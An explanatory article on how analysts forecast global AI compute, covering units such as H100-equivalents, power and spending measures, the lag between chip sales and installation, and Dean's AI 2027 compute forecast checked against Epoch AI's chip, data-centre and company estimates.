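# Forecasting AI compute and deployment: the world total and how it divides among companies, countries and uses

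## What is counted: chips, power, owners and users

Forecasts of AI compute estimate how much processing capacity for AI the world will have at some future date, and how that capacity will divide among companies, countries and uses. AI compute here means the capacity of chips built or adapted for AI, counted across all data centres. A developer's compute limits how large a model it can train and how many people it can serve. Reasonable forecasters disagree about which chips to count, in what unit, at what point between factory and data centre, and whether to credit the firm that bought a chip or the firm that rents it. These choices can change the world total by 40% and one company's compute relative to another's by almost a factor of two.

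### The H100-equivalent

Forecasters convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, or H100e, because chips differ so much in speed that a plain count would be misleading. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to satisfy US export controls, has about 15% of the H100's rated speed. Google's TPU v7 has about 2.3 times the H100's speed.

*AI Chip Sales*, a database from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, converts chip counts into H100 equivalents (H100e). It divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform each second by the H100's peak, then multiplies the result by the number of chips. One million TPU v7s, each equal to 2.3 H100s, are therefore 2.3 million H100e. An 8-bit operation uses eight binary digits to represent each value, and using fewer digits makes arithmetic faster but less precise. Epoch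 AI chose 8-bit operations because developers now widely use 8-bit formats to run models and, at the major labs, to train them.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), the computing-power supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very rapid AI progress, instead uses total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit width of those operations. The H100's TPP is about 15,800. On most chips, halving the bit width doubles the speed, so TPP stays the same and the two measures agree. They differ for chips that don't follow this pattern. The ratings below are derived from Epoch AI's counts of units and H100e and from the chips' published specifications.

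| Chip | H100e by 8-bit speed | H100e by TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Google TPU v4 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| AMD MI250X | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Nvidia GB300 | 2.5 | 3.8 |

The TPU v4 and the MI250X are older chips that gain no speed from 8-bit arithmetic, so they count for twice as much under TPP as under 8-bit speed, but so few remain that this hardly affects the total. The GB300 has a larger effect. It performs 4-bit operations three times as fast as 8-bit ones, which raises its TPP. Buyers had about 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?*, so switching from 8-bit speed to TPP would add nearly 2 million H100e to a world total of about 20 million. The whole increase would go to GB300 owners, and the shares of those who rely on other hardware, such as Google with its TPUs,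 would shrink.

The two counts also include different chips. Dean counts only chips with a TPP of at least 4,000 and at least 4 TPP per square millimetre. Read literally, this rule excludes the H20, which has a TPP of 2,368, and Google's TPU v5e, which has about a fifth of an H100's speed. Epoch AI includes both, and its 2024 estimates include close to a million H20s, equal to about 144,000 H100e, which is a small part of the world total but a noticeable part of China's. Epoch AI leaves out Meta's and Microsoft's in-house chips and the products of several smaller firms, which it guesses together make up less than a tenth of the world's capacity.

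For some Chinese chips, uncertainty about the specifications is a bigger problem than the choice of measure. Epoch AI rates the Siyuan 590, from the Beijing designer Cambricon, at 0.26 H100e based on a reported 8-bit speed. A 16-bit speed reported elsewhere would put it at about 0.35.

Neither measure accounts for memory, though the speed of a running model often depends on it. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?*, a report from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, the H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory and the same processing performance, so it counts as exactly one H100e. Yet it moves data to and from memory at 4.8 terabytes a second, compared with the H100's 3.35, according to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Epoch AI has since built an index of performance at inference, the running of a trained model, that includes memory and communication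 between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, world capacity for agentic inference, in which models work through long tasks in many steps, grew 4.6 times in a year by this index, while 8-bit capacity grew 2.6 times. A company whose chips are newer than average probably has a larger share of the world's inference capacity than of the world's H100e.

### Gigawatts, dollars and tokens

Companies rarely publish how many chips they have. They more often disclose electrical power, spending or the number of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) they process. Each can serve as a measure, but a company's share can differ from one measure to another because companies get different amounts of compute from a gigawatt or a dollar.

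OpenAI is the clearest example of compute growing faster than power. Its data centres had about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, tripling each year. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), the company's compute roughly quadrupled each year over the same period, from 103,000 H100e to 1.74 million. Compute grew faster because newer chips do more work per watt, so OpenAI had about half a million H100e per gigawatt in 2023 and more than 900,000 in 2025. Two companies with equal power can therefore have very different amounts of compute if one bought its chips two years earlier.

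Power figures also need a label showing what they include. The lowest figure counts only the rated draw of the chips. IT power adds the rest of the computing equipment, such as servers and networking, and facility power adds cooling and other overheads. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre's total draw is roughly twice that of its chips. OpenAI did not specify which kind of power its figures measure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes IT power, partly because the result fits better with what OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud services. If OpenAI meant facility power, its compute would be up to 30% smaller, or about 1.2 million H100e.

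Measuring by spending distorts companies' shares of compute more than measuring by power does. Dean estimates that in 2024 Microsoft spent $32 billion on AI servers and gained 800,000 H100e, while Google spent $22 billion and gained a million. Google designs its own chips and pays its manufacturing partners less than Nvidia charges its customers. By Epoch AI's figures for late 2025, Google's TPU v6e gave 5.9 times as much processing performance per dollar as an H100, and Nvidia's GB300 gave 2.3 times as much. If one company had spent a billion dollars on TPU v6es and another had spent a billion on GB300s, they would have had equal shares of spending, but the first would have had 72% of their combined compute. Part of the TPU's advantage arises because Epoch AI prices it near its procurement cost and prices the GB300 at a market rate that includes Nvidia's margin, so an outside buyer would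 pay more for TPUs than these figures assume.

Estimates of power, H100e and spending are all available for OpenAI and Anthropic. An internal OpenAI memo put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts at the end of 2025, a little over 70% of OpenAI's own power, though this is a competitor's guess. Epoch AI's median estimates put Anthropic at 68% of OpenAI in H100e. Anthropic's reported cloud computing bill for 2025 was just over 40% of OpenAI's. The spending ratio may be lower because Anthropic rents many of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which are relatively cheap, and because its spending may have risen late in the year, in which case the annual bill would understate what it had in December. Splitting the two companies' combined compute in proportion to their cloud bills would give Anthropic less than a third of it, compared with more than two fifths if split by power.

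Tokens are the hardest of these units to compare across settings, because the number a chip can produce depends on the model it runs and on how much text the model must keep in view. To convert chips into tokens, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* had to assume that every GB200 and GB300 in the world was serving one model, the open-weight Kimi K2.6. In practice, companies serve different models, and one that offers a small, cheap model can have a large share of the world's tokens but a modest share of its compute.

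### Stock, flow and the installation lag

The stock of compute is everything in existence on a given date, and the flow is what the world adds during a period. Capital spending and chip sales are flows, while a data centre's power capacity is a stock. When the stock grows fast, an actor's share of it can be far from its share of the flow. Epoch AI estimates that the world stock tripled in 2025. Suppose a company has 10% of the stock at the start of such a year and buys 25% of the additions. The additions are twice the size of the starting stock, so the company's share at the end is (10% + 2 × 25%) / 3, or 20%.

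Strictly, a stock should also exclude retired chips. Epoch AI does not subtract them, reasoning that chips last several years and that the last two years of shipments make up most of the total.

The gap between chips sold and chips in use is larger. Epoch AI's totals rest mainly on the revenue that chip companies report, and these companies record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer. That customer may be a server assembler, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, so the chips still have to reach a data centre and be installed. CoreWeave, an AI cloud company, said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by the end of that year it said "weeks".

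Epoch AI calculates how much the delay reduces the total. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. If installation takes one quarter, only the roughly 16 million sold by the end of September were in operation at that date. If it takes two quarters, the figure is about 12 million. The delay has such a large effect only because the total is growing so fast. If the total sold multiplies by *g* each year and installation takes *L* years, the compute in operation is roughly the total sold divided by *g* to the power *L*. A delay of two quarters removes about 42% of the total when *g* is 3, but would remove less than 9% if growth were 20% a year.

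The same choice affects shares. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e are calculated from the power of data centres already in service, so they are operational compute. They amount to under 9% of all chips sold, 11% of the operational total with a one-quarter lag, and between 14% and 15% with a two-quarter lag. The first percentage is a mistake because it compares installed chips with a total that includes chips not yet installed. It is an easy mistake to make because the sold total is better documented than the operational total.

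Company statements do not always distinguish between chips delivered and chips running. Amazon announced in February 2026 that it had over 1.4 million Trainium2 chips "landed", which could mean either. Epoch AI uses 1.4 million as its central estimate of deliveries by the end of 2025, and suggests a margin of about 10% because the wording and date are unclear. Epoch AI's estimate before the announcement was 2.5 million.

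### Owners and users

The company that owns a chip is often not the one that uses it. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent most of it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others. Epoch AI counts rented compute under the cloud company in its figures for owners, and has separate estimates for users. For example, its list of record-holding sites gives SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) as the owner of Colossus 1, a large data centre in Memphis, and Anthropic as the user.

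Ownership figures are also a poor guide to how much compute the labs inside large companies have. Google owned roughly 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, on the sold measure. Epoch AI's median estimate for Google DeepMind, the division that builds Google's most capable models, is 1.58 million, with a 90% interval from 1.0 to 2.5 million. The rest served Google's cloud customers and internal products such as recommendation systems.

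The same chips can be divided by owner or by user, and each division sums to the world total. A table that mixes the two, with Microsoft's whole fleet on one line and OpenAI's compute on another, counts many chips twice. Dean avoids this by keeping separate lists of owners and end-users, each with its own lines for the rest of the United States and the rest of the world.

Some compute does not fit neatly into either list. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud service and runs them on chips that OpenAI does not control, though OpenAI receives part of the revenue. Epoch AI leaves this capacity out of its figure for OpenAI and estimates that including it would raise the figure by about 25%, and by 50% at most.

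### Share times total

Once the definitions match, one identity connects the world forecast to the forecast for any actor. An actor's compute is its share multiplied by the total:

*C = s × T*

An actor's compute *C* is its share *s* times the world total *T*, so the growth factor of *C* is the growth factor of *s* times that of *T*. Dean projected in 2025 that the world total would grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and the leading AI company's share by a factor of 1.5. The company's compute would then grow by a factor of 2.25 × 1.5, or about 3.4, a year. Over three years, the total would grow by a factor of 11.4 and the share by 3.4, so the company's compute would grow by a factor of about 38, close to the fortyfold increase that Dean expected by December 2027.

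The identity can also be used to infer a change in share that nobody has measured. Epoch AI's median estimates imply that OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of 4.5 in 2025. If the operational world total tripled, as the sold total did, OpenAI's share rose by half. A share cannot keep growing at this rate, because it cannot exceed 100%. A company that started at 5% would have all the compute in the world in less than seven and a half years.

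Because *C* is a product, an estimate of it combines the errors of both factors, and the error in *T* is common to every actor. Epoch AI therefore warns users of its ownership data that it may be possible to tell which of two companies has more Nvidia chips even when their intervals overlap. Much of each interval's width may come from uncertainty about how many chips Nvidia sold in total, and a higher or lower total would move both companies' estimates in the same direction. With that total held fixed, the overlap can disappear.

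## Forecasting the world total from spending, chip supply and power

A top-down forecast estimates the world's total AI compute before dividing it among companies, countries or uses. To estimate the total, forecasters extend the past growth of chip sales, divide expected spending by the cost of compute, or estimate either how many chips can be made with the supply of the scarcest component or how much computing the available electricity can power. For the end of 2027, these methods give totals from about 100 million H100e to more than 200 million, compared with about 20 million sold by the end of 2025.

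### From yearly additions to a stock

Trends in sales, spending and component supply all point to how much compute the world adds each year. Turning additions into a stock takes one equation:

*S(t) = S(t − 1) + F(t) − R(t)*

Here *S(t)* is the stock at the end of year *t*, *F(t)* is the compute shipped during the year, and *R(t)* is the compute retired. If every chip lasts *L* years, *R(t)* equals *F(t − L)*, and the stock is the sum of the last *L* years' shipments.

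Chip retirements matter little while growth is fast. If shipments multiply by *g* each year and chips last *L* years, the retired fraction of everything ever shipped is 1/*g*^*L*. With a four-year life, that is 4% when *g* is 2.25, but it would be 48% if shipments grew 20% a year. A forecaster can ignore retirements today, but doing so would badly overstate the stock a few years after growth slowed.

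The stock, *S*, and annual additions, *F*, grow at the same rate only after growth has been steady for some time. Ignoring retirements, the stock grows in a year by a factor of 1 + *F(t)*/*S(t − 1)*, which can be well above the growth factor of *F* if most of the existing stock is recent.

### Extending the trend

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the compute sold each quarter had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year from 2022, with a 90% interval from 2.7 to 4.1. At that rate, quarterly sales double every seven months. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of quarterly sales in H100e, and the line's slope gives a constant yearly growth factor. The headline described growth in total capacity, but the fit uses quarterly sales, so it shows the trend in additions to capacity. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that additions had grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024,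 which is a doubling every nine months.

Most of the difference arises because the January trend includes the surge of 2023, while the October trend starts after it. In 2023, quarterly additions were growing roughly sixfold a year as customers rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's revenue from computing products rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending January 2023 to $38.9 billion in the next and $102.3 billion in the one after.

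A new fit to Epoch AI's quarterly estimates from January 2026 separates the effect of the period from that of new data. The table gives yearly growth factors for H100e sold per quarter.

| Makers included | Q1 2022 to Q3 2025 | Q1 2024 to Q3 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All in the data | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| Nvidia and Google only | 3.5 | 2.9 |

Starting in 2024 lowers the growth factor from 3.9 to 2.7 on the same data. The 3.9 is higher than the published 3.3, probably because it leaves out the last quarter of 2025, for which Epoch AI had only partial data. Adding that quarter lowers it to 3.4.

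Epoch AI's series also includes chips from Amazon, AMD and Huawei only from 2024, so they appear all at once and look like growth. Epoch AI thought the effect was minimal because it put these companies below 10% of production in early 2024. But in its quarterly estimates they account for 25% of the H100e sold in the first quarter of that year, and leaving them out lowers the long trend from 3.9 to 3.5.

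The small remaining drop from 2.7 to 2.5 comes from new data. The October fit includes more recent sales, and Epoch AI had by then cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 deliveries. Epoch AI also saw signs of further slowing since 2024, but they were not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia recorded no sales of its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

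Estimates of the growth rate can vary widely with the choice of data series and period. An older trend from Epoch AI, which covers only Nvidia chips and starts in 2019, well before the boom, shows cumulative computing power growing by a factor of 2.3 a year.

The world added about 13 million H100e in 2025. If annual additions grew 3.3-fold each year, the total sold would pass 200 million by the end of 2027. If they grew 2.5-fold, it would reach about 135 million. The lower rate is the better starting point because the higher one averages a surge with the slower growth that followed.

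### Dividing spending by cost

Companies announce their capital spending up to a year ahead, so a forecaster can use their budgets to estimate chip purchases that have not happened yet. The additions to world compute are

*F = K × a / c*

where *K* is capital spending, *a* is the fraction that goes to AI hardware, and *c* is the cost of that hardware per H100e. If *a* stays constant, only the growth of spending and the improvement in price-performance matter. Epoch AI uses spending growth of 70% a year at the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre companies, and chips that become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The product is 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2. Epoch AI allows for error by calling this "2-3×" growth in capacity.

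The factor of 2.2 applies to annual additions, which by Epoch AI's estimate grew 2.7 times in 2025. The world stock tripled that year. At the end of 2024 the stock was about 6.7 million H100e, of which about 4.9 million had been added during the year. If additions had grown 2.2 times in 2025, they would have been about 10.8 million, enough to raise the stock to 17.5 million, or 2.6 times its starting level. About half of the gap between 2.2 and the actual tripling therefore comes from comparing growth in additions with growth in the stock.

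The rest comes at least partly from price-performance, which improved faster than usual in 2025. At the prices and volumes in Epoch AI's January data, Nvidia's customers paid an average of about $25,800 per H100e in 2024 and $17,500 in the first three quarters of 2025. A dollar bought 48% more compute, mainly because Blackwell chips replaced the H100 and related chips. Using 48% instead of 30% raises the method's forecast from 2.2 to 2.5. Because the 30% is a long-run average of large jumps and quieter periods, the method will tend to underestimate growth when buyers switch to a new generation of chips and overestimate it between switches.

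The fraction *a* probably rose as well. Dean forecast that AI servers would take about 57% of capital spending at Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in 2025, up from 44% in 2024. That rise alone would make the growth factor for AI server spending 29% larger than the one for capital spending. Applying both corrections gives growth of 3.2 times, more than the estimated 2.7, so at least one of them must be too large.

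*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720–740 billion, up from at least $640 billion as of January. Amazon plans to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. In the third quarter, they spent 84% as much as in all of 2024. If they meet their plans, they will have nearly tripled their annual spending in two years, again growing it by about 70% a year.

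Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). If that covers the same four companies, their spending would grow by about 60%. SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI, plans to raise its spending from $88.1 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, mostly for its Colossus data centres, according to the *Financial Times*, as cited in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

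If price-performance improves 30% a year and spending grows 70% in 2026 and 60% in 2027, sales would be about 29 million H100e in 2026 and 60 million in 2027. That would bring the total sold to about 110 million by the end of 2027, well below the 135 million projected from the sales trend.

Financing could keep spending below Bank of America's upper estimate. Amazon, Google and Meta together now spend more on capital projects than their businesses generate in cash. Their combined free cash flow was minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026, down from $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares, and Meta is seeking $95 billion, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Spending in 2027 therefore depends partly on outside investors, who cut the four companies' market value by about $900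 billion after the third-quarter results.

### Finding the scarcest component

Money cannot buy chips that factories are unable to make. An advanced AI chip needs three specialised inputs:

- logic wafers, the silicon discs on which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors;
- high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron;
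- advanced packaging, mainly TSMC's CoWoS process, which joins the processor and the memory.

If the world has supplies *W*, *M* and *P* of these inputs and each chip needs *w*, *m* and *p* of them, the number of chips it can make is

*N = min(W/w, M/m, P/p)*

Multiplying *N* by the average chip's rating in H100e gives the compute added that year. Only the scarcest input limits *N*, so doubling the supply of wafers doesn't raise it if memory has already run out.

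Epoch AI estimated that the four largest US designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic wafers. Packaging and memory therefore limited AI chip production. Designers could get more wafers by outbidding makers of phones and PCs, but more packaging or memory required new production lines.

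### The AI 2027 forecast

Dean's April 2025 forecast for the AI 2027 scenario is the most detailed published use of this method. It projects that world AI compute will grow from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25 times a year. Dean gets that rate by multiplying annual growth of 1.35 times from better chips by 1.65 times from more chips.

The growth factor of 1.35 a year extends Epoch AI's historical trend in chip efficiency, meaning performance per unit of chip area. Dean checked it against Nvidia's plans. He expected a Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 but 2.4 times as large, which would make it 2.5 times as efficient. Three years of growth at 1.35 times a year also gives about 2.5.

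The 1.65 comes from expected growth in packaging and memory. TSMC planned to expand its advanced packaging capacity by a factor of 1.6 a year through 2026, and SK Hynix projected similar growth in memory demand. Dean expected both industries to exceed these rates and double capacity each year, because they had more than doubled it in 2024. He then divided this factor of 2 by 1.2, because newer chips need more complex packaging and taller stacks of memory, which lower yields. Wafers were not a limit, since AI chips had used at most 3% of TSMC's two most advanced production lines in 2023.

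Dean's yearly production figures let a reader rebuild the stock. He assumes that about 2 million H100e existed before 2023 and that chips last roughly four years. All figures below are in millions of H100e.

| Year | Production | Previous stock plus production | Dean's stock | Implied retirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 2024 | 5 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| 2025 | 11 | 19.5 | 18 | 1.5 |
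| 2026 | 25 | 43 | 40 | 3 |
| 2027 | 60 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The implied retirements are uneven because Dean rounded his totals. A strict four-year life gives totals of 43 million for 2026 and 101 million for 2027. Either way, retirements remove only about 5% of all production through the end of 2027, and that year's production accounts for well over half of the final stock. For 2027, Dean also assumes that AI systems will be helping to design chips, which raises the average new chip from 2.2 to 2.4 H100e. Without that help, production in 2027 would be 55 million H100e.

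### How the forecast did in 2025

Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025 was 10% below Epoch AI's later estimate of about 20 million sold. Sales are the right comparison because Dean calculated his total from shipments. Compared with installed chips, the forecast would look 12% too high if the lag between sale and installation is one quarter, and 50% too high if it is two.

Dean and Epoch AI also use different units. In Dean's unit, total processing performance, Epoch AI's total would be nearly 22 million, which would make his forecast about 18% too low. Two smaller differences roughly cancel. Dean includes 2 million H100e from before 2023 and subtracts about 2 million for chips retired by the end of 2025, whereas Epoch AI's data start in 2022 and subtract no retirements.

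The yearly additions show a larger miss. In millions of H100e:

| | Dean | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Added in 2023 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Added in 2024 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Added in 2025 | 11 | about 13 |

Dean expected the stock to grow by a factor of 2.1 in 2025, while Epoch AI estimates that it tripled. His total was still close to Epoch AI's because he started from a larger stock, 8.5 million H100e at the end of 2024, compared with slightly under 7 million in Epoch AI's data. Their estimates of Nvidia's sales in 2023 are close, at 1.2 million and 1.1 million H100e. They disagree mostly about Google's TPUs and other chips, which Dean put at 0.8 million. Epoch AI estimates 0.2 million for TPUs, and its data for that year leave out the smaller makers.

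Dean's forecast for 2025 may have been too low because he deducted for manufacturing difficulty. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from about 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 a year later and 70,000 at the end of 2025, taking the midpoints of the ranges Epoch AI uses. Average capacity was about 2.1 times as high in 2025 as in 2024, close to the doubling Dean expected before he divided by 1.2 for manufacturing difficulty. Without that division, his method would have given 2 × 1.35, or 2.7, which matches the growth in additions that Epoch AI later estimated. This suggests that more complex packaging reduced output less than Dean expected, though a match in one year could be luck.

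Dean's forecast of 100 million for the end of 2027 now looks more likely to be too low than too high. Additions need only double each year from 13 million in 2025 to reach it. Spending is also running above his forecast. He expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres in 2026, while Epoch AI wrote in May 2026 that AI capital spending would approach an annualised $1 trillion.

### Memory, and then wafers

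Packaging stopped being the tightest limit during 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), TSMC's expansion eased the shortage just as the four US designers began using nearly all of the world's HBM. US export controls had freed some supply by largely shutting Chinese buyers out of the HBM market, but each new chip needs much more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as an H200. Because the B300 is also about 2.5 times as fast, it needs about a fifth less memory per H100e of compute.

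Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. All three suppliers have effectively sold out, and some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. Memory's share of spending on chip components rose from 52% at the start of 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

A shortage of this kind also makes the spending method less reliable. If memory makers raise prices, each dollar of capital spending buys less compute and the usual 30% improvement in price-performance shrinks, so spending can grow much faster than compute. Rental prices for AI chips already rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI.

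So far, the shortage has not stopped growth. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, doubled its shipments between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. That is about 2.5 times the TPU shipments in Epoch AI's data for the same quarter of 2025, which is growth in line with the world trend.

Advanced wafers may be the next limit. Nvidia's Rubin moves to TSMC's 3-nanometre process, where AI chips will take a larger share of production, so designers will find it harder to get more wafers by outbidding other customers. Dean expected wafer supply to slow growth in chip production from a factor of 1.65 a year to about 1.25 after 2027. With chips still improving by a factor of 1.35 a year, the compute added annually would then grow by a factor of only 1.7 a year, far below any rate since 2022.

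Data on wafers and packaging also show, roughly two to four months ahead, how many chips can arrive, because factories make a chip's logic about 16 weeks before the finished product ships and package it about 8 weeks before. Longer forecasts by this method depend on guesses about new factories and yields, as Dean's did.

### Taking electricity as the limit

Electric power caps the compute that can run at one time, however many chips companies have bought. The largest stock that can operate is

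*S = P / e*

where *P* is the power available to AI data centres and *e* is the power needed per H100e, including cooling and other overheads. Dean, who used power as a check and not as a limit, expected AI to need 15 gigawatts worldwide at the end of 2025, 29 a year later and 62 at the end of 2027.

Dean placed 50 gigawatts of the 2027 total in the United States, less than 4% of the country's generating capacity. But he projected that US capacity would rise by about 70 gigawatts between early 2025 and 2027, and his figures imply that AI would add at least 40 gigawatts of demand over the same period.

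The value of *e* is uncertain enough to change the conclusion. Dean's figures for the end of 2025 imply 0.83 kilowatts per H100e. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated that chips equal to just over 15 million H100e would draw more than 10 gigawatts before overheads. Doubling that to cover servers and cooling, as Epoch AI recommends, gives about 1.3 kilowatts per H100e. OpenAI's disclosed power implies about 1.1 kilowatts per H100e, probably without cooling, which supports a figure nearer to Epoch AI's. If Dean's estimate for 2027 is too low by the same proportion as his 2025 figure is below Epoch AI's, his 100 million H100e would need about 100 gigawatts, not 62.

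Chips are becoming more efficient, but not fast enough to prevent rapid growth in power demand. Dean assumes that computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.26 each year. If the total stock of computing grew by a factor of 2.5 each year, its power demand would still about double annually.

A power shortage might not reduce chip sales at first. Buyers could take delivery and wait for a place to plug the chips in. Installed compute would then fall further behind the total sold, and a forecast based on sales would miss the gap. With the total sold growing 2.5 times a year, each extra quarter of delay would cut installed compute by about a fifth.

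There is less evidence that power already limits the world total than that memory does. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, a pace that would be hard to sustain if developers could not find electricity for their largest sites. However, Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft lowered its 2026 spending plan in October because other companies were late in delivering data-centre capacity. Late power connections could have contributed to those delays, but so could slow construction or missing equipment, and the cut was only $5 billion out of $175 billion.

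## Building the total from chips, sites and companies

A bottom-up count estimates the world's total AI compute by adding up the chips each maker has sold, the capacity of each data centre, or the compute each company uses. The last section tested Dean's forecast against one such count, a total of 20 million H100e built from chip sales. All three methods rely on incomplete data. Chip makers report revenue but seldom quantities, satellite images show buildings but not the chips inside them, and few companies disclose enough for outsiders to estimate their compute.

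### Chips: revenue divided by price

You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, explain how Epoch AI turns company accounts into chip counts. For each chip model in each quarter, the number sold is

*N = R × h × s / p*

where *R* is the maker's revenue from computing products, *h* is the fraction that comes from hardware (95–99% at Nvidia), *s* is the model's share of hardware revenue, and *p* is its average price. Multiplying each *N* by the model's rating in H100e and adding up the results gives the total sold.

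In spring 2025, for example, Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s, the weakened chip it made for China. Reported prices that year ranged from about $10,000 to $13,000, so Nvidia sold between 354,000 and 460,000 of them, equal to 53,000–69,000 H100e. Any error in the price makes the count wrong too.

Nvidia publishes its computing revenue every quarter and gives considerable detail about which chips earned it. Other makers disclose less. AMD combines AI chips with ordinary server processors in its accounts, so Epoch AI relies on the company's statements that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024 and more than $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Google doesn't report what it spends on TPUs, so Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom earned about $20 billion from AI semiconductors in its 2025 fiscal year. About 65% of that came from custom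 chips, and Google probably bought about 90% of those, or roughly $12 billion worth.

Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU by dividing its estimated production cost by one minus Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60% margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. Epoch AI considers margins from 50% to 65% plausible, which would put this chip's price between $2,000 and about $2,860. For the same revenue, the lower price implies 43% more chips than the higher one.

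The mix of chip models matters even more than the margin. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its TPU estimates after experts advised that Google switches production to new generations faster than Epoch had assumed. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by 5%, but its estimate of their combined compute rose by 36%, because it now counted more of them as recent, faster models.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, excluding sales to China. These figures provide one direct check on Epoch AI's model, which estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.54 million Blackwell chips. At 2.5 H100e per Blackwell chip, the model's total is 10.7 million H100e, about 7% below Huang's 11.5 million.

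The close match for Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks. You et al. found a bug that had made their code use higher prices than they intended. Fixing it pushed their Hopper count above Huang's figure, so they raised their price assumptions, and the count returned almost to where it started. They had partly fitted the prices to Huang's figure, which was supposed to test them. The Blackwell estimate, which is 15% too low, is probably a better guide to how far off the method can be when no such figure is available.

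### Sites: from cooling equipment to chips

The second count starts from the buildings. Almost all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the size of a data centre's cooling system shows roughly how much power its computers can draw. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database, researchers count the cooling units and fans visible in satellite images and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Then

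*IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead*

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. To get facility power, Epoch AI multiplies IT power by 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for other operators, unless it has better information about the site.

At one Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure calculated from the water flow listed in a permit.

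Epoch AI then divides IT power by the power each installed chip needs, including its share of the server and network equipment. Based on figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), 100 megawatts can run about 69,000 H100s or about 48,000 GB200s, and the GB200s are worth 121,000 H100e. Guessing the wrong chip generation could therefore put the compute estimate off by more than 40%, even if the site's power is known exactly. When the owner hasn't disclosed its chips, Epoch AI assumes the site holds whatever that owner was buying one quarter earlier, so the site-based estimate depends partly on the chip-based one.

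Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of reference values based on other evidence, such as a known number of chips, but Epoch AI had tuned the model using the same data. Misidentified equipment can cause much larger errors. Researchers first mistook the air-cooled condensers on a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of its size. Amazon's standard buildings can lead to underestimates because they have no obvious outdoor fans but can hold tens of thousands of chips.

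Permits help fill some of these gaps. Data centres in the United States usually need air-quality permits for their diesel backup generators, and the generators' combined capacity is often close to the site's peak demand. Backup capacity is becoming a less reliable guide at the largest sites, some of which have much less backup power than they use. For Stargate Abilene, the Texas site that Oracle runs for OpenAI, Epoch AI had six sources that put each building's facility power between 139 and 190 megawatts, and it chose 147.

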